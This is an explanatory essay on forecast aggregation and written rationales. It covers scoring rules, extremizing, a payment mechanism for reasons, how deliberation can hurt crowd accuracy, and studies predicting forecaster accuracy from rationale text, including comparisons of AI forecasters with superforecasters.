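# Do written rationales improve forecast aggregation, and should AI forecasters have to give them?

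## Forecasts, reasons and the people who use them

A forecast usually takes the form of a probability, and the person or program that gives it often adds written reasons, called a rationale. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether the US Federal Reserve will cut its interest rate at its next meeting. One gives 88% and writes that futures prices and the betting site Polymarket both put a cut at about 90%, and that she has nothing to add. The other gives 99% and writes that hiring has slowed for three months and that most voting members of the Fed's rate-setting committee have said in speeches that they want to cut. Someone who sees only the numbers can average them and get 93.5%, while someone who also reads the rationales learns that the lower figure is more or less a copy of a market price and that the higher one rests on two facts anyone can check. It is still hard to say how much weight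 each forecast should get, because the traders behind the market price have presumably seen the same hiring figures, and the 99% may be overconfident.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes forecasts of the Fed's September 2025 meeting. The company's superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, held at 100% that the Fed would cut rates. The market stood in the low 90s, and an AI system that the Financial Times tested on past meetings dipped below 90% before converging. In its rationale a week before the meeting, the system listed its anchors as Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities. The Fed did cut. One correct call is weak evidence of skill, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but readers could see from the AI's rationale where its number came from.

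Such cases raise several practical questions. Does a combined forecast become more accurate when forecasters read each other's reasons, or when whoever combines the forecasts gives more weight to the better-reasoned ones? When the forecaster is an AI, do its reasons help the people who use the forecast, do they match what actually produced it, and should anyone require them?

### Scoring and combining forecasts

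The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster reports *p*, her expected score is

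*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The last term remains however good she is; it comes from the unpredictability of the event. The formula also shows what a forecast of 100% risks. It beats a forecast of 88%, in expectation, only if the true probability is above 94%.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance occur. Calibration can be easy to achieve. In the spring 2026 tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran for AI forecasters, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.22, but it would have been useless. Suppose another program gives 80% to a third of the questions and 10% to the rest, and the events happen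 at exactly those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.11, because it has discrimination, the ability to tell apart events that will happen from those that will not. (In studies of people who use AI, the same word means telling right AI answers from wrong ones.) A written reason might help with either calibration or discrimination. Noting how often similar events usually happen should help calibration, while discrimination depends on facts about the particular case.

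Aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. The simplest rules are the mean and the median, which is the middle value. Suppose five forecasters give 5%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. The mean is 63% and the median is 75%. If the event happens, the mean gets a Brier score of 0.137 and the median 0.063; if it does not, they get 0.397 and 0.563. The mean's Brier score is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average of the individual scores, and the improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. In this example, if the event happens, the individual scores average 0.224, which is 0.137 plus the variance of 0.087. The median has no such guarantee, but one extreme forecast barely moves it, and Metaculus uses it for yes-or-no questions.

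The forecaster who said 5% may have misread the question, or she may be the only one of the five who saw this morning's news. Neither rule can distinguish these cases, because the number is the same in both. Her reasons would probably show which is right.

### Four things a rationale might do

Writing reasons might improve the writer's own forecast. Someone who has to write out the case for No before choosing a probability may notice that she had overlooked it. Metaculus instructs the AI forecasters, or bots, that it runs itself to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then a rationale, before giving a probability. Longer reasoning seems to help language models. Metaculus ran eight models, each at standard and higher reasoning effort, and the higher-effort version did better in all eight comparisons (one-sided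 p = 0.004, though every pair answered the same questions, so the eight results are not independent). Nobody has to read the reasoning for the forecast to improve, so the model's owner could delete the text afterwards.

The reasons might also inform other forecasters, who then revise their forecasts. Metaculus compares the bots with professional forecasters, or Pros, who can see one another's forecasts and talk in the comments under each question. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. But team members share numbers, links and encouragement as well as arguments, so those trials do not isolate the effect of the reasons. A forecaster also gains nothing from a reason she has already taken into account.

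Rationales can also help an aggregator decide how much weight to give each forecaster. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski (2026) used language models to score tournament rationales for sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers. The scores correlated with accuracy, but they identified likely underperformers more reliably than they distinguished the best forecasters from good ones. A forecaster's past accuracy was still a better predictor than the scores. If that holds generally, rationales should be most useful for weighting forecasters with no track record.

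Finally, a rationale might help a user judge how far to trust a forecast. She typically has one forecast in front of her and a decision to make. She needs a rationale that raises her reliance, meaning how often she follows the AI's answer, when the forecast is sound and lowers it when it is not. A rationale that persuades her to rely more on good and bad forecasts alike doesn't help her. There is reason to doubt that ordinary reading is enough to tell them apart. Karvetski also found that human ratings of rationales tracked accuracy less consistently than the markers did and gave disproportionate weight to length. Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification".

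Evidence that rationales do one of these jobs well is not evidence that they do another. For instance, if writing reasons helps only the forecaster who writes them, an aggregator loses nothing by ignoring them, and a rule that AI forecasters must publish theirs would need some other justification.

### What an AI forecaster writes

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a set procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying one in July 2026. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, helper models that each research part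 of the question. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it returned a probability of 7%, four reasons and a list of 212 sources.

Four reasons supported the forecast. First, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work have not produced a vaccine. Second, the project's timetable leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. Third, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and air-cleaning equipment is expensive to install. Fourth, the United States does not count colds well enough to verify that they had halved. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording.

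The point about counting colds concerns how the question would be settled, not how many people fall ill. A reader who cares about colds might therefore reasonably take the 7% as a little too low for her purposes, which she could not have learned from the number alone.

The rationales that AI forecasters give differ in when and how they are written. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it gives its answer. Because a language model produces each word based on the words so far, the trace can affect the answer. A summary of the trace is shorter and meant for a reader, and whoever or whatever writes it decides what to leave out. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed, so it cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still be a good argument for it.

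Working systems blur these distinctions. FutureSearch's text began by describing what "the agents' reasoning centers on", so it was a summary of what several models had written. The bots that Metaculus runs write their reasons before the number, which makes the text part of a trace. But each bot does this five times and submits an aggregate of the five numbers, so no single text led to the submitted figure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the company Cassi has several models make forecasts and another model analyze their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

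Readers outside the companies see only the end result of this process. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of human experts and presents the AI rationales "as supplied by each forecasting system". Readers cannot tell from that description whether a rationale is a trace, a summary or a later justification, let alone whether it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match what produced the forecast.

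### How accurate the best AI forecasters are

At the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones on tournament-style questions. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from time series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and half are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries and was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

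The claim of "parity" rests on not rejecting the hypothesis that an AI system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, which is weaker than showing that they are. The institute's one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

Harford reports that by October the best specialized systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and the typical superforecaster scored 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A forecaster who is certain and right every time would score 100, and one who always answers 50% would score 50. Someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. That is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, compared with 0.138 for the ordinary person.

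Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The AI systems have since answered newer questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, a method it admits grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters of 2024 also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The company also suggested that the AI systems might have copied market prices, since the institute had earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. These are fair criticisms of the benchmark. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would provide newer human forecasts, but the company noted that the superforecasters might still work alone.

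The design of Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, avoids most of these problems. Bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same weeks, the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, and the Pros can confer. In spring 2026 the two sides had 99 scored questions in common. Metaculus picks the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, combines each team's forecasts (by the median, for yes-or-no questions), and compares the teams with a logarithmic score. For an event that happens, the bots get 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), so zero means a tie and a negative number means the Pros did better.

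| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

When Good Judgment wrote its reply, it could still cite the Pros' large leads in this series as support. The two seasons since then have removed that support. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and on December 1 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a Pro lead of 0.26 points a question (two-sided p = 0.935). If the Pros give 80% to an event that happens, bots score −20 by giving it about 65% and −0.26 by giving it 79.8%.

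The Pros kept some advantage that isn't visible in the averages. In spring they did better on 64% of the questions, and the averages were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were larger. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The bot team's result also depended a good deal on selection. The ten best bots were nearly level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Without track records to select by, an aggregator would be in a much worse position, and a signal in the rationales would be useful in that case.

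In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. But the experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would, within the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and AI then did so.

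### When the user knows less than the forecaster

When human experts were clearly better forecasters than AIs, a user could compare an AI's forecast with what she or an expert knew, and look for mistakes in the rationale. That check is becoming less reliable. Most users forecast more like the ordinary person, who scores 62.8, than like a superforecaster. When such a user disagrees with one of the best systems on an ordinary tournament question, she is more likely to be wrong than the system is.

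In the July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview. His reason is respectable, given how badly forecasters have done on AI, but anyone who dislikes a forecast could give the same one.

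A rationale lets such a user check whether a cited fact is true, whether the system understood the question, and whether it relied on a market price. It is much harder for her to judge how the system weighed its reasons, because the four reasons for the 7% forecast on the common cold would seem just as plausible with a forecast of 2% or 15%.

She could ignore the written reasons for a forecast of next month's interest rate decision and rely on the system's record, as people do with weather forecasts. No comparable record exists for forecasts about colds in 2040, because nobody has yet been able to score an AI forecast made fourteen years ahead. Conditional questions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Users depend most on the written reasons when past accuracy offers the least guidance, but those are also the questions where researchers have the fewest outcomes for testing whether the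 reasons are reliable.

Some users want reasons for a purpose other than judging the number. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision makers need to understand why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. The philanthropists behind the colds project can do little with the 7% alone, but if they are warned that people may not use the sprays, they can work on that problem. For that purpose the reasons have to be true, and it hardly matters whether they influenced the model's forecast. It matters more to a user deciding how far to trust the 7%. If something else produced the number, she can find all four reasons sound and still know little about whether 7% is right.

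## When reasons carry information that probabilities do not

Suppose two forecasters, Alice and Bob, start from even odds on some event, and each clue they find doubles the odds that it will happen. Each finds two clues and so reports 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The right combined forecast depends on whether they found the same clues.

| Clues in common | Different clues in total | Correct odds | Correct combined forecast |
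|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 0 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent given the outcome, meaning that someone who already knew whether the event would happen could learn nothing about one clue from another. Alice and Bob report the same two probabilities in all three cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can be right every time. The mean and the median, for example, give 80% in each case. When the correct figure is 94%, answering 80% raises the expected Brier score by about 0.02, from the 0.055 expected for the correct answer. Readers can count the clues if Alice and Bob list them.

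Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one and flips it, and it lands heads, so the probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If each saw a different flip of that coin land heads, the combined forecast should be 4/5.

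Overlap can also change the direction in which a combined forecast should move. Suppose Alice and Bob start from even odds and both know a strong clue that multiplies the odds by four. Each also has a separate private clue that halves them, so each reports odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Counting the shared clue only once, the right combined forecast is 50%. With a third forecaster who knows the shared clue and has another private clue that halves the odds, the right combined forecast falls to 33%, although all three reported 67%.

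### Guessing the overlap

An aggregator who has only the numbers can still guess how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The aggregator can extremize the average forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%, for example by raising the odds to a power. Alice and Bob's odds of 4 to 1 stay the same with an exponent of 1, become 8 to 1 with an exponent of 1.5, and become 16 to 1 with an exponent of 2. These are the three answers in the table, so choosing an exponent amounts to guessing how many clues Alice and Bob share.

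There is good reason to extremize an average forecast at least a little. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is not calibrated, and lies too close to the base rate, the frequency with which such events usually happen. If several people each say 90% on the basis of different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than anyone's alone, but the mean and the median both stay at 90%. In Satopää and colleagues' model, extremizing an average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, unless all the forecasters use the same information. The average should be extremized more for big, diverse groups and less for people who collaborate or use the same sources. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), an earlier version of their paper,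 adds that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because each member already uses most of what the team knows.

Pushing the average forecast away from 50% is a shortcut that goes wrong when the base rate is far from 50%. Satopää and Ungar consider a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the aggregator should raise the 30%, whereas pushing it away from 50% would lower it. If two forecasters both said 30% on independent evidence, the correct figure would be 42%. Squaring the odds while ignoring the base rate would give 16%.

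An aggregator typically chooses how much to extremize based on what worked on past questions. The amount is therefore a guess about how much forecasters' information usually overlaps, and it can fail badly on an unusual question. If ten forecasters all copied a 90% market price, as the first forecaster did in the Federal Reserve example, an exponent of 2 would turn that one price into 99%. Even a quick look at the rationales would prevent this mistake.

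### A model of shared and private information

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) offer a general model of why rationales help. They divide the information about an event into pieces that are independent given the outcome. Alice alone might know one piece, Alice and Bob another, and everyone a third. A forecaster's signal is the sum of the pieces she knows, and it determines her probability. Others can work out the sum from her probability, but they need her rationale to learn the individual pieces.

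The forecasters report one after another. Part of each new signal is redundant, because some earlier forecaster already had those pieces, and the rest, called the residual signal, is new. When everyone gives a rationale, an aggregator only has to add up what is new. After *t* forecasters, the correct log odds (the logarithm of the odds) are

prior log odds + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₜ,

where ψᵢ is the change that forecaster *i*'s residual signal justifies. If Alice and Bob share one clue, she contributes two doublings and he contributes one, which makes 8 to 1.

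Without rationales, the aggregator has to work with whole signals. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the signals follow bell curves and that any two forecasters have the same share ρ of their information in common. The best estimate is then

prior log odds + (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₜ) ÷ (1 + (*t* − 1)ρ),

where λᵢ is the change that forecaster *i*'s whole signal justifies. With ρ = ½, Alice and Bob's four doublings shrink to 2.67, which gives 86%. In this version of the model a piece can be strong or weak, so rationales might show that the shared piece was worth one doubling, which would make the answer 89%. They might also show that it was worth two (80%) or nothing (94%). Even an aggregator who knows exactly how much forecasters overlap in general has to settle for a compromise between such cases.

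The second formula also implies a limit on what a crowd can achieve, because *t* forecasters are worth *t* ÷ (1 + (*t* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* likewise found that when sources are positively dependent, the value of each additional one can fall very quickly. How much rationales add depends on how the overlaps are arranged. The table uses the formulas of Srinivasan and colleagues to show how many independent forecasters each group is worth when its members have a quarter of their information in common.

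| Forecasters | Probabilities only | With rationales, if new information runs out quickly | With rationales, if all overlap is one piece that everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.75 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 37.75 |

When new information runs out quickly, rationales only help the group approach the same limit of four with fewer people. When everyone shares one piece of information, the gain is very large, because an error in that piece affects every forecast equally and averaging never removes it. An aggregator who has the rationales can count the shared piece once and then add everyone's private information.

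In this model, writing a rationale does not make the writer's own forecast more accurate, and a single rationale is useless because a reader needs at least two to see an overlap. The argument therefore applies to forecasters who read one another's rationales and to aggregators who read them all, but it gives no reason to attach a rationale to a single forecast for a single user.

### Paying for reasons

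Writing a rationale takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people. To address this, Srinivasan and colleagues designed a payment scheme they call a deliberation mechanism. A principal, who wants the forecast, pays the experts who write reports and the supervisor who reads them.

1. The experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports and all the probabilities the supervisor has given so far.
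2. The expert reports a probability and decides whether to write a rationale as well.
3. The supervisor reads the report and gives the principal an updated probability.
4. When the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor according to the log score of every probability she gave, meaning the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened.
5. The principal pays each expert in proportion to how much the supervisor's log score improved after that expert's report.

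Suppose the supervisor is at 80% after Alice's report, and one new clue in Bob's report moves her to 89%. Bob earns ln(0.889 ÷ 0.8) = 0.105 units if the event happens and loses 0.588 units if it does not, for an average gain of 0.028 units. If he had only repeated Alice's clues, the supervisor would have stayed at 80% and he would have earned nothing. If writing the report takes $10 of Bob's time, the principal must make each unit worth about $353 to cover that cost, so Bob either gains $37 or loses $207. The model assumes that experts care only about their average earnings, but many people would not accept that gamble.

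So far, Bob has no incentive to write down his reasons. He has read everything that came before him, so a supervisor who trusts him will adopt his probability whether he explains it or not. His rationale would help only the experts who come later. The supervisor cares about them because the principal pays her at every step. She therefore commits to leaving her probability unchanged whenever an expert gives no rationale, so an expert who doesn't explain his number earns nothing.

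Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. If the supervisor believes Bob, she will adopt whatever probability he reports, and the log score pays him most on average when he reports the one he holds. The guarantee for his rationale is weaker, because any rationale that supports the same probability earns him the same amount. He neither gains nor loses by making one up. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying him based on the supervisor's later scores. A false account of his clues would then cost him money, since later experts could not tell which of their own clues were new.

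The result assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, knows how information tends to overlap, reasons perfectly and fully understands the rationales. The supervisor must also keep her promise to ignore unexplained probabilities, even though one from an honest expert is still informative and using it would improve her score. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the supervisor, since nobody would have to pay it and its operator could presumably make it follow the rule. For questions whose outcome nobody will learn, they describe a variant that stops at a random moment and scores everyone against the final probability. They leave experiments to future work.

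### When exchanging probabilities is enough

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem appears to make rationales unnecessary. He proved that if two honest, rational people have the same prior, and their probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. They can reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities, without giving reasons. Alice states hers, Bob infers what she might have seen, updates and states his own, and they repeat the process. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such people can, with high probability, come within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows.

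Forecasters who share only their probabilities may agree on a poor forecast. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each flip a coin in private and forecast whether the two results differ. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately and neither has a reason to revise, although they would know the answer for certain if they showed each other the coins.

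Kong and Schoenebeck proved that this cannot happen when people's private information is independent given the outcome. In that case, people who agree have already combined everything they know. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) also found that people who reach common knowledge of their beliefs have made the best use of their independent private signals. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) proved a related result for substitutes, which are signals that are less useful to someone who already has the other. The two coins are complements, because they are decisive together but useless separately.

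If Alice and Bob know that they have no clues in common, exchanging probabilities is enough. Bob hears 80%, infers that Alice's clues double the odds twice more, and says 94%. Now suppose they think it equally likely that they share two clues, one or none, and that each clue would have halved the odds if it had come out the other way. When Bob hears Alice say 80%, he works out that the right figure is 85%. Alice then does the same, and they stop there. Listing their clues would have taken them to 80%, 89% or 94%, depending on whether they shared two, one or none. Their lists are complements in the same way as the coins, though they might seem to be substitutes, because nobody can tell from one list how much the two overlap.

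An aggregator can also find this out without rationales. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) considers a quantity that is the sum of independent pieces, one known to all the forecasters and one private piece for each of them. With 100 forecasters and pieces of equal variance, the best possible combination of their estimates has a squared error only about 4% lower than having no forecasts at all. But the aggregator can ask one forecaster to predict another's estimate. She doesn't know the other's private piece, so she answers with the common piece. The aggregator can then subtract the common piece from every estimate to get the private pieces, and add them all to the common piece to get the exact quantity.

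When forecasters' information overlaps in more complicated ways, the aggregator may need one question for each forecaster, and some questions ask what one person expects another to expect of a third. The experts must also know in detail how everyone's information is related. Listing reasons is easier, but someone then has to read and compare them.

### How sharing reasons can make a crowd worse

The benefits described so far depend on somebody counting each piece of evidence only once. But forecasters often read each other's reasons and revise their forecasts before an aggregator averages them. If one argument persuades everyone, a mistake in it shifts all their forecasts in the same direction, and averaging cannot cancel the error.

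The five forecasters in the previous section said 5%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% about an event that then happened. Their individual Brier scores averaged 0.224, and their mean forecast scored 0.137. If the forecaster at 5% had first circulated a persuasive argument, and after the others replied they had all revised to 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 65%, the average individual score would have improved to 0.179. But the mean forecast's score would have worsened to 0.176, and the median's from 0.063 to 0.16. The average individual score improves only because the forecaster who started at 5% becomes much more accurate, while the other four become less accurate. The mean forecast gets worse because its advantage over the average individual score equals the variance of the forecasts, which falls from 0.087 to 0.003, nearly twice as much as the average score improves. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes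 this trade-off as a race in which a group becomes more accurate if its diversity falls more slowly than its members' average error.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, looked for the conditions under which discussion helps a group that then takes a majority vote. They simulated groups of nine people with, in most cases, five sources of evidence. Discussion helped when everyone shared a good deal and no evidence was easier to pass on than the rest. It also let people combine pieces of evidence that meant little separately, like the two coins. They found four situations in which discussion could do harm:

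- each person starts with evidence that nobody else has;
- people share very little but readily absorb what they hear;
- some evidence is much easier to share than the rest;
- some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In all of them, a few pieces of evidence influence too many votes. For instance, when each person shares any given source with a probability of only 10%, a single misleading source may be the only one that gets shared. Everyone absorbs it, and a correct majority becomes a wrong one, even though the group's total evidence pointed the right way. Something similar could easily happen among forecasters, since a striking news story is probably easier to pass on than a table of base rates.

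People may also share evidence selectively. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group in which those who disagree with the majority disclose the evidence for their own side and everyone else keeps quiet. In its example, five items of evidence favor option *a* and four favor option *b*, so *a* is better. Three people hold three items each. Two of them have two items for *a* and one for *b*, so they vote for *a*. The third has two items for *b* that the others lack, and discloses both. The others now each have three items for *b* and two for *a*, so the group unanimously chooses *b*. Since nobody disagrees any longer, nobody discloses the evidence for *a*.

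Large groups can recover from this. If enough supporters of *a* remain after the switch, they become the dissenters and disclose their own evidence, and Bauer and Haret show that all the evidence is then likely to become public. A forecasting team of five or ten is less likely to recover. Panels of similar AI models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the majority's view prevailed in such panels whether or not it was correct.

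These are arguments against letting forecasters influence one another and then giving every revised forecast equal weight, not against collecting reasons. An aggregator could collect each forecaster's probability and rationale before any of them sees another's, and then compare the rationales herself. The forecasters' errors would stay as independent as they were, and she could still count the clues.

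She would have to be good at recognizing shared clues, though. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, a reader sees exactly which clues each forecaster used and knows what each is worth. A real reader has to notice that "hiring has slowed" and "the last jobs report was weak" are probably the same clue, and decide how far it should move the odds. If Alice and Bob have the same two clues but describe them differently, a reader who counts four will say 94% when the answer is 80%, which is as bad as the reverse error. A reader who knows she can't tell repeated clues from new ones should ignore the text and guess the overlap as she would from the numbers alone, so she gains nothing from the rationales. If she overestimates her ability, she may do worse than if she had never read them.

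## Does the text of a rationale predict accuracy?

Comparing the clues in rationales is hard, and a reader who does it badly gains nothing. But if careful forecasters write differently from careless ones, she might still benefit from recognizing the kinds of writing that usually accompany accurate forecasts, without knowing what any particular clue is worth. Old forecasting tournaments are a good place to look for such differences, because their archives contain hundreds of thousands of probabilities with reasons attached, and the outcomes are now known.

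### Early studies

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) collected 55,099 forecasts with written rationales from 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. It ranked the users by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the best 500 with the worst 500. The best forecasters wrote longer rationales, with more numbers, more quotations from outside sources and less emotional language. They wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. They also made more statements that a program classed as uncertain.

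Programs that learned from these texts could tell the best 500 users from the worst 500 about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Leaving out everyone in the middle makes the task easier. With the best and worst 1,000, which is nearly everyone, the success rate was about 65%. Zong and colleagues also ranked users by each user's first rationale. Of the 50 users ranked highest by BERT, the best-known model they used, 70% were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking users by the Brier score of the same first forecast gave 64%. So one short text was at least as informative as one outcome, and it was available before the outcome was known, although one outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

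Zong and colleagues found a different pattern for uncertain statements in a second dataset, 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. They measured each error against the analyst's own average, and the more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. Both results can be true if good forecasters hedge more than bad ones, but each forecaster hedges most on the questions she knows least about. Nineteen analysts are too few to settle the matter.

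Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits that psychologists had already linked to good judgment. The first is using comparison classes, which are similar past cases that suggest how often something happens. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, a first step toward estimating a base rate. The second habit is dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting views. Forecasters who do this use words like "however" more often, while those who list reasons for one side use more words like "moreover".

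They measured both habits with programs that mostly count words signaling each one, then correlated the results with accuracy. The correlation coefficient *r* is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, forecasters' accuracy correlated with their use of comparison classes at .18 and with dialectical complexity at .20. In the ACE tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015, the correlations were .32 and .28. Longer rationales showed more of both habits, but both habits predicted accuracy better than length did. Tentative wording correlated with accuracy at .17 in 2019 but hardly at all in ACE (.03), so it is not a dependable sign even for finding good forecasters.

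### Sixty patterns and one score

It is hard to tell from word counts that a forecaster has ignored the evidence against her view, because no particular word indicates this. The Explanation Quality Markers that Karvetski introduced in June 2026 instead use a language model to read the rationale. Most of the data again came from ACE, specifically from Good Judgment's winning team, so the results are not independent of that tournament's earlier results.

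The archive had 424,764 rationales, but many were useless. "Affirming prior forecast", a stock phrase from a menu, appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only the first rationale that each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 pairs of forecasts and rationales on 368 questions. Half of these rationales had 35 words or fewer.

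1. The researchers described sixty patterns in a sentence or two each and predicted whether each would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.
2. For every pair, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, its resolution rules, the date, the probability and the rationale. The model scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).
3. They dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales.
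4. They combined the other fifty into one composite score with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weight to zero if the pattern adds too little.
5. To avoid testing the weights on the data that produced them, they divided the data into five parts, fitted the weights on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the fifth.

For example, on December 20, 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before January 1. He wrote that time was running out, and that the United States kept bringing up nuclear weapons, which Kim had shown no willingness to discuss. A reader checking this rationale against the list would probably find the patterns *Timing* (he uses the time left before the deadline) and *Causal Reasoning* (he names something that drives the outcome), but no base rate. She would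 also notice that 2% is a sensible forecast for someone with these beliefs, which is another pattern on the list.

The study measured accuracy in two ways. The first, for single forecasts, was the Brier score of the median of the eleven most recent forecasts by other people, minus the forecaster's own Brier score. A positive number means her forecast was more accurate than that median. The second, for forecasters, compared each person's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions and averaged the results over a season. It covers the whole time a question was open, so it also rewards forecasters who keep their forecasts up to date.

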